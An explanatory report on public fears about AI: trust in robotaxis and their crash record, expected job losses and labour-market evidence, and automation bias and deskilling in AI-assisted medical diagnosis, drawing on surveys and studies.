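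Britons are only slightly more distrustful of robotaxis than Americans, though they have had far less opportunity to try one. In matching YouGov polls of about 1,000 adults each, 79% of Britons and 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and 59% of Britons and 53% of Americans said they would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances. According to the London Assembly, 42% of Londoners opposed the use of such vehicles in the city in June 2026, and 29% supported it. Their most common worry was how the vehicles would respond to emergencies and other unexpected situations (48%), followed by road danger (41%).

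YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that their greatest fear was job losses rather than physical danger.

### How much safer a machine has to be

Many of the Birmingham participants in 2016 would not accept driverless cars that halved the number of deaths. Researchers have since tried to measure how large an improvement people want. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, gave 499 people descriptions of traffic risk at different levels and asked whether they would accept it. Some judged the risk from human drivers and others the risk from self-driving vehicles. For each kind of vehicle, the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

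share who accept the risk = *a* − *b* × log(risk)

They then compared the risk levels at which equal shares of respondents accepted self-driving and human-driven vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable. By that standard, the driverless cars in the Birmingham example could cause no more than 200 to 250 deaths a year, compared with 1,000 for human drivers, so it is not surprising that 500 seemed too many. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than that of current traffic.

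In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), which reports three experiments with 4,566 people in total, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan attribute the extreme safety demands for self-driving cars to algorithm aversion and to most people's belief that they drive better than average. If a woman thinks she is half as likely to crash as the average driver, a car twice as safe as the average driver will seem no safer to her than driving herself, so she will have no reason to switch. The researchers found both biases hard to overcome and suggested that companies may be wrong to rely so heavily on safety when they promote the cars.

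YouGov's 2026 figures suggest that overconfidence is the smaller of the two causes. 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer than a driverless car, and 72% thought the same of a car they drove themselves. Most people who trusted their own driving more than a machine's apparently trusted an average person's more too. But YouGov did not ask how much safer they thought each was, so the effect of overconfidence may be larger than these figures show.

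People can also have good reasons to demand extra safety. A software fault, unlike one driver's bad habit, can affect a whole fleet on the same day. Driverless cars may also kill different people than human drivers would have, and some of those killed will be pedestrians who never agreed to the change.

However, waiting also leads to deaths, an additional 500 for each year of delay in the Birmingham example. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled the spread of self-driving cars in the United States under many different assumptions. In most cases, allowing cars that were only slightly safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. This result depends on the early cars being safer and on the public continuing to accept them after the first deaths. AAA's 2018 figures give some reason to doubt the second condition.

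### Who gets the blame

In Tempe, both the software and the human supervisor failed. Federal investigators found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that the company had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The woman Uber employed to supervise the car had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the supervisor, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

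The public might well have divided the blame in a similar way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) presented participants with imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine had killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warn that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty software, and suggest that national safety rules may be a better safeguard than lawsuits.

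Liu and Du (2022) seem to have found the opposite in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*. Their participants judged crashes caused by automation more harshly than equivalent crashes caused by humans, and assigned more blame to the automation and its makers. The two findings are compatible, because Liu and Du compared a machine's error with a human's, while Awad and colleagues found leniency toward the machine when both had erred in the same crash. People may therefore judge a machine less harshly when a human is also at fault.

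A robotaxi has no driver who could share the blame, so the company is the obvious one to blame. Most people may prefer this, since respondents in 2016 mostly held the organisation using a machine or its manufacturer responsible, and hardly ever the machine. However, 40% of Americans in YouGov's survey named confusion over liability after accidents as a disadvantage of driverless taxis.

### The crash record

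The most detailed comparison between robotaxis and human drivers comes from Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees. They analysed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They used police records, with an allowance for unreported crashes, to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Compared with that estimate, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes in which someone died or appeared to be seriously injured.

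An 85% reduction leaves 15 serious crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had, so by this measure the cars are between six and seven times as safe. That would meet the standard of four to five times as safe that Liu, Yang and Xu found, but not the hoped-for hundredfold improvement.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. An insurer has reasons to want accurate figures, but the study was not an independent check because Waymo took part in it.

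The mileage in the 2025 comparison was too small to show whether the cars prevent deaths, because fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to travel. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same death rate *r*, the chance that it would drive *m* miles without a death is e^(−*rm*). For that chance to fall to 5%, the distance must be:

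*m* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would have proved little. Waymo's mileage has grown since, which makes it easier to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

The comparison also left out most difficult conditions, since it covered only ordinary streets, not motorways, in four cities with little or no snow. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober person in a new car would come closer to Waymo's record. Injury rates also miss some kinds of bad driving. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, and the company recalled its software to fix this.

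One company's safety record does not apply to another's cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. The case is a good reason to be cautious about safety figures that companies compile themselves. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders often cannot calculate a crash rate.

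In a YouGov poll, 65% of Americans said an average driver was safer than a driverless car. They were probably wrong about Waymo's cars on the streets where those cars were running, but YouGov did not specify a company or type of road. Respondents thinking of a snowy motorway, or of a company that had published no comparable figures, had better grounds for their answer.

### Robots in homes and hospitals

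In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 59% of the UK public thought robotic care assistants could be unsafe and hurt people, and 40% thought they might be unreliable and delay urgent care. Fewer people, 42%, expected driverless cars to cause more accidents than human drivers, but this does not show that people fear care robots more, because the question about robots did not involve a comparison with human carers. Someone who thought a robot might drop a patient, but less often than a nurse would, could still have said that robots could hurt people.

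No record like Waymo's exists for robots that lift or wash people, and the closest long record comes from factories. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths in 26 years, most involving stationary robots. This is a small number, but factories keep many robots behind fences and train nearby workers. A care robot has to touch someone who may be too frail or confused to move out of the way, so the factory figures are little help in estimating how often it would injure a patient.

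## How much do people fear unemployment, and does the labour market bear them out?

In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. McClain and Park report that the share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, a change too large to be chance. In 2024, young adults were less likely than middle-aged adults to expect job losses, but they are now about as likely as everyone else under 65. Adults 65 and older are noticeably less pessimistic, with 63% expecting fewer jobs.

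People in other rich countries have similar expectations. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among the 3,304 who had not read any of the study's political statements, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 24% expected an increase. But when the researchers asked the same people to describe the likely effects in their own words, only 37% gave a pessimistic answer, while 30% said they did not know or wrote something too vague to classify. Many people who predict fewer jobs evidently have no clear idea how that would happen.

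### What the British expect

The April 2026 study by King's College London included unusually detailed questions about job losses. It surveyed employers, members of the public (1,215 of them in work), 1,000 university students and 1,002 people aged 16 to 29. There are no British figures from 2016 for comparison, because the Royal Society's survey did not cover employment.

| View | Public | Workers | Students | Employers |
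|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI | 69% | 69% | 68% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 54% | 55% | 37% |
| AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates | 17% | 21% | 33% | 49% |
| AI is likely to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | 56% | 58% | 63% | 59% |
| AI will replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years | 44% | 45% | 62% | 26% |
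| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 23% | 34% | 10% |
| New jobs will appear fast enough for society to adapt | 16% | 18% | 24% | 35% |

Employers answered the question about the next three years for their own organisation, and everyone else answered it for entry-level roles in general. People aged 16 to 29 mostly gave answers close to the public's, though 28% of them expected civil unrest.

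The forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who made it in 2025 and has since suggested that jobs will change and adapt. Reading such a specific figure may have led some respondents to agree with it. But they did not accept every forecast they read, and were much more willing to believe in job losses than in new jobs. Only 25% of the public thought it likely that AI would eliminate 90 million jobs worldwide within five years and create nearly twice as many, a prediction based on work by the World Economic Forum.

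Students were the most worried about unrest and entry-level work, but they were also more hopeful than the public about new jobs. Both answers make sense for people about to look for a first job in an economy that AI is changing. The public seems to share the worry about entry-level work, with 38% naming junior staff in professional roles as the workers most at risk, 22% naming people in routine manual jobs, and 12% naming senior managers.

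Half of the public thought that widespread job losses from AI would be worse than a normal recession, because AI would keep improving and take more jobs before workers could recover. A bookkeeper laid off in a normal recession can expect companies to need bookkeepers again when sales pick up, but the job may not come back if a program has taken over the work. Among employers, 39% shared the public's view, while 31% thought the job losses would be milder than a normal recession because AI would create opportunities at the same time.

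### Why people fear less for their own jobs

Among the same British workers, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses but only 38% about AI replacing their own job, so at least 31% were worried about the economy but not about their own position. These two views could both be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the damage to the economy would be severe, but nine in ten workers would keep their jobs.

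People may also be too optimistic about themselves. The employers' answers fit this explanation, since 63% worried about the economic effect of job losses but 45% about AI replacing jobs in their own organisation. But employers decide whether to cut those jobs, so some may know that they have no plans to do so. Better evidence comes from Germany, where Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, asked 3,012 workers how much of their occupation a machine could take over. They compared the answers with experts' estimates of the share of each occupation's core tasks that a computer or computer-controlled machine could already perform. On average, workers guessed too low, and those in the most automatable occupations were furthest off.

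Workers may know their jobs better than the experts do. A rating based on a list of tasks can miss the customer who will only deal with one particular clerk, or the old equipment that only one worker can operate. In the King's study, 48% of workers said AI could do very little or none of their daily work to their own standard. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to say it could do at least some (49% against 33%), and more likely to worry about losing their jobs to it (45% against 34%). This suggests that people's worry about their own jobs depends at least partly on how much of the work they think AI can do.

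Knowing more about AI, however, seems to increase this worry. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers in six rounds up to March 2026. People who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who did not. Among users in the same broad occupation, estimates were 3.2 percentage points higher for each additional ten hours of use a week. Those who used AI for programming or mathematics also tended to be more afraid than those who used it for writing. This may be because programmers see AI do the central part of their job when it writes working code, while a manager who uses it to draft emails may just finish earlier. People who already feared for their jobs may also have started using AI more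 to keep up.

Workers in the American survey put their chance of losing their job to AI at 20% on average, but few may actually have put it near that figure. Among those who did not use AI at work, 53% gave a figure below 5%, as did 40% of those who used it. A smaller number of very frightened workers pulled the average up. The British results fit this pattern better than they fit the average, since in both countries many workers feel quite safe and a minority feel in serious danger.

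News coverage could widen the gap between fear for oneself and fear for everyone else, because people learn about their own job by doing it and about other people's jobs largely from the media, which report a layoff of 5,000 people but not a company that keeps its staff. Battiston and colleagues found that reading a fictitious politician's three-paragraph warning about AI and automation raised by 12.1 percentage points the share of participants who mentioned job losses when arguing about policy. How much the news contributes to this gap is unknown. The arithmetic of the one job in ten probably explains much of it, and the German results suggest that excessive optimism explains some of the rest.

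### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

Workers who lose their jobs may care about who or what replaces them. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) reports 11 experiments and surveys on this question, with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. In one scenario, a company that needed to cut costs could replace its staff with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine this as an observer or as one of the employees about to lose their job.

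*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of people considering someone else's job loss preferred the company to bring in other people rather than robots, compared with only 40% of those imagining the loss of their own job. The same pattern appeared in measures of sadness, anger and frustration. *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (Technical University of Munich, 2019) reports that it also held among people who had recently become unemployed.

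Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to self-worth. Someone who loses a job to a colleague may conclude that the colleague is better at it, but people compare themselves less with machines. Participants still saw robots as the greater threat to their economic future. A worker replaced by another person can look for the same work elsewhere, but a machine that can do the job at one company can probably do it at others.

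Every participant in these experiments had to imagine a job loss and could choose only the replacement, so the results do not show that people would accept automation. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and a translator who felt no rivalry with an assembly-line robot in 2019 could well feel some with a program that translates novels.

Fuchs suggested that workers' representatives might resist automation less strongly than outsourcing. Research cited by Battiston and colleagues lends this some support. It found that automation and AI did not win votes for candidates promising to protect workers the way moving jobs abroad did.

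People who lose their jobs can lose more than income. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and classified workers by what they valued most in their jobs. Only 26% mainly valued the pay and benefits. A third valued the work itself, 23% the company of others, and 17% the status. The proportions were similar for high and low earners and for manual and office workers.

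Jacobs also asked workers how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs. Most would leave for their full salary or less, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. Workers who thought AI more likely to take their jobs were willing to leave for less. Perhaps they valued the job less because they expected to lose it anyway, though Jacobs notes that pessimistic people might give gloomier answers to both questions. Google DeepMind, an AI developer Jacobs is affiliated with, supported the survey.

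### Telling people about the risk

If workers underestimate their risk, correcting them might change their plans. Lergetporer and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of the German workers in their study what share of the core tasks in their occupation a machine could do. This raised the group's concern about their working future by 9.7% of a standard deviation, a small effect that would move a worker in the middle of the range past about 4% of the others.

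The information changed plans more among workers in highly automatable occupations. Without it, they put their likelihood of taking further training at 37.6% on average. The information raised that figure by 4.6 points and their likelihood of retraining for a different career by 5.2 points. Workers in less automatable occupations hardly changed their plans, so the gap in willingness to train between the two groups nearly closed. Employers may react similarly. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation raised the likelihood that German tax advisory firms planned more staff training by about 5 points, from 76%.

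In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh studied about 4,300 American workers and found that those who feared automation more were also more inclined to retrain, change occupation, join a union and support higher taxes and government handouts. Insecure workers might want all these things anyway, which could explain the correlation. But in an experiment within the study, changing people's estimate of their own risk affected their views on redistribution and their intention to join a union.

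General forecasts seem to influence people less than information about their own jobs. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, showing some of them no forecast and others a forecast that AI able to transform society would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or a universal basic income. ScienceBlog reports that the survey ran in March 2024. Many participants may have found a date of 2026 hard to believe at that time.

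All these experiments measured what people said they would do, which can differ greatly from what they do. Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of real petitions on AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did when given the link. Signing took a minute or two, while retraining takes months and costs money, so the German increase of about 5 points probably overstates how many more people would enrol. The German workers most often cited money (45.4%) and a lack of support from employers (45.0%) as reasons for not taking further training.

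### Retraining and taxes

When King's College London asked the British public to choose between opposing statements, 53% chose a government guarantee of retraining and support for workers who lose their jobs, while 27% said individuals should mainly keep their own skills up to date. Most of this support seems to be for other people's benefit, since only 29% of workers expected to have to retrain for another career because of AI.

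In Britain, 53% of the public wanted to tax businesses that use AI in place of staff and spend the money on retraining, even at the cost of slower adoption. 21% opposed extra taxes on companies even if some workers lost out, and 26% did not know. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a poll in which 69% of American workers supported a similar tax on large companies, with the money going to an unemployment fund. The two results may be closer than they look, because 72% of the British respondents who chose an option chose the tax.

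Employers were more divided, with 49% for the tax and 43% against. They split almost evenly on whether to protect jobs even if growth slows (48%) or encourage AI even if some jobs are lost (47%), whereas the public chose protection by 53% to 22%. Yet 51% of employers supported guaranteed retraining. They may find retraining easier to accept because the statement did not say who would pay for it.

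The kind of threat people imagine may affect which policy they prefer. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. These workers apparently cared more about restraining the machine than about compensation, as Jacobs's findings would suggest for people who value their work for more than the pay.

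### The American labour market so far

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But hiring had stalled, and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). These totals do not indicate mass unemployment, but they cannot show whether AI has destroyed jobs in some occupations while other employers were hiring.

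To look for such damage, Hartley and colleagues compared occupations that language models could affect a great deal with occupations they could hardly affect, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Their model has this form:

outcome = *occupation effect* + *month effect* + *β* × (exposure × after ChatGPT) + error

The outcome is, for example, the share of workers in an occupation who become unemployed in a given month. The occupation effect accounts for lasting differences between occupations, such as builders losing their jobs more often than accountants, and the month effect accounts for bad months that affect everyone. Exposure measures how far a language model could speed up the occupation's tasks, and "after ChatGPT" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. If AI is putting people out of work, *β* should be positive, because unemployment should rise more in exposed occupations than in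 others.

For every additional ten percentage points of predicted AI use in an occupation, the monthly share of workers becoming unemployed rose by 0.14 points (standard error 0.12), an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Job advertisements fell by 2.7% (standard error 2.7%). Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears have not come true and that the data rule out anything close to large-scale displacement.

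The upper limit on the first estimate is roughly 0.14 + 1.96 × 0.12 ≈ 0.37 percentage points. About 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a typical month, so the data are compatible with an increase of a third. That would be far from mass unemployment, but workers in the affected occupations would notice it. One alternative measure of exposure, which Anthropic based on how people use its AI, also gave a statistically significant 11% fall in advertisements. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because companies already under pressure to cut staff may adopt AI faster, which would make AI use partly a result of the decline. The advertisements they studied end in February 2025 and the unemployment figures in November 2025, before the newest models were released.

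The model also cannot detect a drop in hiring that AI causes equally in every occupation, since the month effect would absorb the whole change and *β* would be zero. Such a uniform drop is unlikely for now, because companies use AI much more in some occupations than in others, but this limitation could matter if AI becomes useful almost everywhere.

### Young workers and entry-level jobs

A company can shrink its staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. This would hurt young people looking for a first job most, and it would not show up in layoff statistics. Most research up to 2025 found little effect on total employment, but Hartley and colleagues cite several studies that found harm concentrated among young and entry-level workers in the United States, including *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). Both can be true because workers in their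 early twenties are a small part of the workforce, so a fall in their employment barely changes the total.

British research has similar findings. According to King's College London's summary of a 2025 study by Bouke Klein Teeselink, one of its lecturers, hiring fell after 2022 in companies and occupations more exposed to AI. Junior positions accounted for most of the decrease, and openings fell most for software engineers, data analysts and IT specialists. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), Klein Teeselink says the public's worries about entry-level roles match these findings.

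The number of entry-level jobs advertised in Britain fell by 32% between the launch of ChatGPT and June 2025, according to the job search site Adzuna. When King's told the public about the fall, only 10% thought AI had contributed most, while 20% named rising employment costs, 16% a weak economy, and 31% a combination of causes. Many of the same respondents expect huge job losses in the future, so their pessimism doesn't seem to come from blaming AI for all of the decline so far. A government review in 2026 found suggestive evidence that AI had contributed, but concluded that it was too early to establish the cause.

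### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

American companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. If 1.1% of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs become unemployed in a typical month, that is about 1.8 million people, and the layoffs attributed to AI equal around 0.3% of that total.

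The true number could be higher or lower, because companies choose what reasons to give. An executive who lost customers or hired too many people has an incentive to blame AI, which makes the cuts sound like progress. In the King's study, 64% of employers said investors, shareholders or senior leaders were encouraging them to use AI, and these people would probably welcome such an explanation. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of upsetting their staff or customers. The count also leaves out people who were never hired, who may be the main victims if young workers are suffering most.

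Surveys of employers have similar weaknesses. In the King's survey, 22% of British businesses that use AI said they had made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of it. The figure is a share of businesses, not of jobs, so a company that left one post vacant counts as much as one that dismissed a thousand people. Managers also can't know for certain how many people they would have employed without AI.

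AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that data centre construction has raised employment 319,000 above its previous trend. That is more than the number of layoffs attributed to AI, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The layoffs are a total over three and a half years, and many of those people will have found new jobs. The construction figure is an estimate of extra jobs at one time, many of which will end when the buildings are finished. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and a graphic designer who loses a job in one city cannot easily become an electrician at a building site in another.

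### Two years and twenty years

American workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average. If they were right, about 0.9% of workers would lose their job to AI each month, nearly as many as now become unemployed for all reasons combined. Hartley and colleagues first asked this question of all workers, including those who did not use AI, in March 2026. Eight months later, unemployment was 4.0%, so losses on that scale were clearly not under way unless almost everyone affected had found another job immediately. The most frightened workers were therefore probably wrong about the speed, though more than a year of the two-year period remained.

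The 71% who expect fewer jobs in 20 years are predicting a much slower change, which current figures can hardly test. If AI reduced the number of jobs by 0.5% a year, ordinary changes in the economy could hide the loss in any one year, but after 20 years the number of jobs would have fallen by about 9.5% (1 − 0.995²⁰). Even then, unemployment might not rise much if the workforce also shrank, for example because more people retired, so a low unemployment rate would not necessarily prove the 71% wrong.

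History gives a better reason to doubt these fears. Jacobs notes that the US labour secretary was already asking in 1927 whether machines simply dispensed with workers, and jobs have persisted since. Most of the studies of industrial robots that Lergetporer and colleagues cite found no effect on total employment, though some workers had to change jobs. But earlier machines mainly took over routine work and left people with tasks that needed judgement or language. AI can also do some of those tasks, so past recoveries are weaker evidence about the next 20 years than they would be for another generation of factory robots.

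## Do people fear relying too much on machines, above all for diagnosis?

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of the UK public in late 2024, the most common concern about using AI to assess cancer risk from a scan was that professionals would rely on it too much, in place of their own judgement. This worried 64% of respondents, and 60% had the same worry about using AI to assess welfare claims. Asked about language models such as ChatGPT, 66% feared that relying on them would make people worse at solving problems.

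Doubts about whether the technology works explain only part of this fear. Only 26% thought the cancer program would be unreliable, so at least 38% feared over-reliance without expecting the program to be unreliable. Because 86% called the program beneficial, at least half of the public must have both seen a benefit and feared over-reliance. These views are consistent, since a doctor has little reason to keep checking a program that is nearly always right.

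Over-reliance means trusting or depending on a machine more than its performance warrants, or so much that human skill and judgement weaken. The term covers at least three fears. The first is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, as when a radiologist notices a tumour but accepts a program's "all clear". The second is deskilling, which becomes apparent only when the machine is off and, for example, a radiologist can no longer find a tumour without it. The third applies to everyone, not just professionals: a student who takes every answer from a chatbot may never get used to working things out, and the effect might take years to appear in any test.

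Many people fear that relying on machines will weaken people's thinking, but the fear may not be very strong. Only 47% were concerned about language models overall, so at least 19% picked weaker problem-solving from a list of drawbacks without being concerned about the technology itself. On the other hand, participants in the 2016 dialogues raised a similar worry without being given a list.

### Who should have the final say?

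The fullest account of what people want from automated diagnosis is *Future data-driven technologies and the implications for use of patient data* (Castell, Robinson and Ashford, 2018), which reports on a public dialogue that Ipsos MORI ran for the Academy of Medical Sciences, an independent body that represents British medical science. Ipsos MORI held day-long workshops in London, Sheffield and Cardiff in February 2018 with 30 members of the public and 23 patients with a range of physical and mental conditions. About two-thirds of these 53 participants came back for an evening session the following week, where 15 health professionals joined them. Facilitators presented eight case studies, then made each one more extreme to find out what people would not accept.

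| Case study | How public and patients responded |
|---|---|
| Automated 3D scans in pregnancy | Universal support |
| Searching hospital patients' records for undiagnosed kidney disease | Useful as a warning, but the surgeon should decide what to do |
| A finger sensor that measures the risk of Parkinson's disease in hospital patients | Divided, because some would not want to hear of a risk they had not asked about |
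| A camera under the bed at home that photographs feet for signs of heart failure | Acceptable with consent, though some wanted to control when it took pictures |
| An insulin implant that gives doses automatically and alerts doctors | Benefit large enough to outweigh the loss of privacy |
| Software that looks for signs of psychosis in notes or speech | Least trusted, and acceptable only as a guide for clinicians |
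| Sorting cancer patients into treatment groups by their genes | Highly beneficial, with worries about insurance and future access to care |
| Sharing records of how well drugs work with companies | Acceptable for the public good, but not for marketing or insurance |

Participants also supported using machine learning to read eye and lung scans, which facilitators also mentioned. They found it easy to understand how a program could examine an image, and expected it to be faster and probably more accurate than a person. They found it much harder to imagine how software could draw conclusions from what someone wrote or said. Many doubted that a machine could ever diagnose a complex mental illness, and a minority would have objected even if it did so perfectly.

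Patients and members of the public wanted the clinician to have the final say, even in some cases where the algorithm was more likely to be right. Doctors in London pointed out that if a program detected an acute kidney injury, an operation could not take place, whatever the surgeon wanted. Participants still thought the program should only raise the alarm and the surgeon should make the decision. They believed diagnosis needs human intuition, which they did not expect a machine to match. They also valued their relationship with their doctor and wanted to hear results from a person.

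The health professionals were the most enthusiastic group, and some wanted hospitals to adopt machine learning as quickly as possible. One in Sheffield imagined a program that graded scans green, amber or red. Patients with a green result could go home, so one specialist could supervise three scanners and spend 20 minutes instead of five with anyone who needed it. Some professionals raised the risk of deskilling but still expected care to improve overall. A London doctor, who no longer had to spend so much time on the basics, disagreed that technology was deskilling: "I don't feel deskilled because of technology, in fact I feel more skilled". Another professional asked how a doctor could judge a program's diagnosis without knowing how the program had reached it.

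Professionals, rather than the public or patients, raised deskilling in the discussion of scans. The public and patients seem to have assumed that doctors would still be able to recognise a machine's mistakes, although their demand that doctors have the final say depends on that ability. Facilitators chose the most engaged people for the evening sessions, so quieter or less interested participants had less influence on the results of those sessions.

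Disbelief about software that analyses language may have weakened since 2018, because so many people have now talked to a chatbot. But in the American healthcare survey of June 2026, people still wanted a human in charge. Those who would work with the technology have similar preferences. About a tenth of the UK's roughly 800 breast-screening readers answered the survey in *AI in breast screening mammography*, and respondents preferred a program that replaced one of the two people who read each mammogram. Earlier research with women of screening age also found more support for partial than for full replacement.

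### Following a machine that is wrong

Experiments show that doctors do follow wrong advice from machines. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI program, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

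| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, so it exaggerates the harm. The radiologists also knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake, and programs in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how many cancers they would miss because of it in a hospital.

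A program can also mislead by failing to mark anything. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, published in July 2026. Ten NHS breast screening readers examined 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the program had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers the readers detected fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the program.

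When the program marked healthy tissue as suspicious, by contrast, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% unaided. A mark gives the reader a spot to inspect and dismiss, but nothing prompts a second look at an area the program left blank. Eye tracking gave this explanation some support. With the program, readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often on the cases with missed cancers (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47), though such a small difference seems unlikely to explain the whole fall. The experiment used few cases and an unusually high share of program errors, and every reader did the unaided round first.

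How much this matters depends on how often the program misses a cancer. Suppose it marks 85 cancers in every 100 and misses 15. If having the program lowers readers' detection of those 15 from 71% to 39%, they miss about five more cancers in every 100 (15 × 0.32 = 4.8). To compensate, they would have to find about five more of the 85 that the program marks. Automation bias can therefore seriously harm some patients even when the program helps patients as a whole. A program that misses fewer cancers reduces this harm, even if doctors trust it just as blindly.

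Experience seems to offer some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for weak, bulging blood vessels on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the program wrongly reported a bulge, the share of scans that inexperienced doctors rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The very experienced doctors' ratings did not change. With only three doctors at each level, the difference could partly reflect who happened to take part, but it agrees with the pattern among Dratsch's radiologists.

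Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases, which suggests that deference is a general weakness in how doctors take advice.

### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

To study deskilling, researchers have to test how people perform after the machine is taken away. The best-known attempt involves colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The standard measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI programs draw a box around possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

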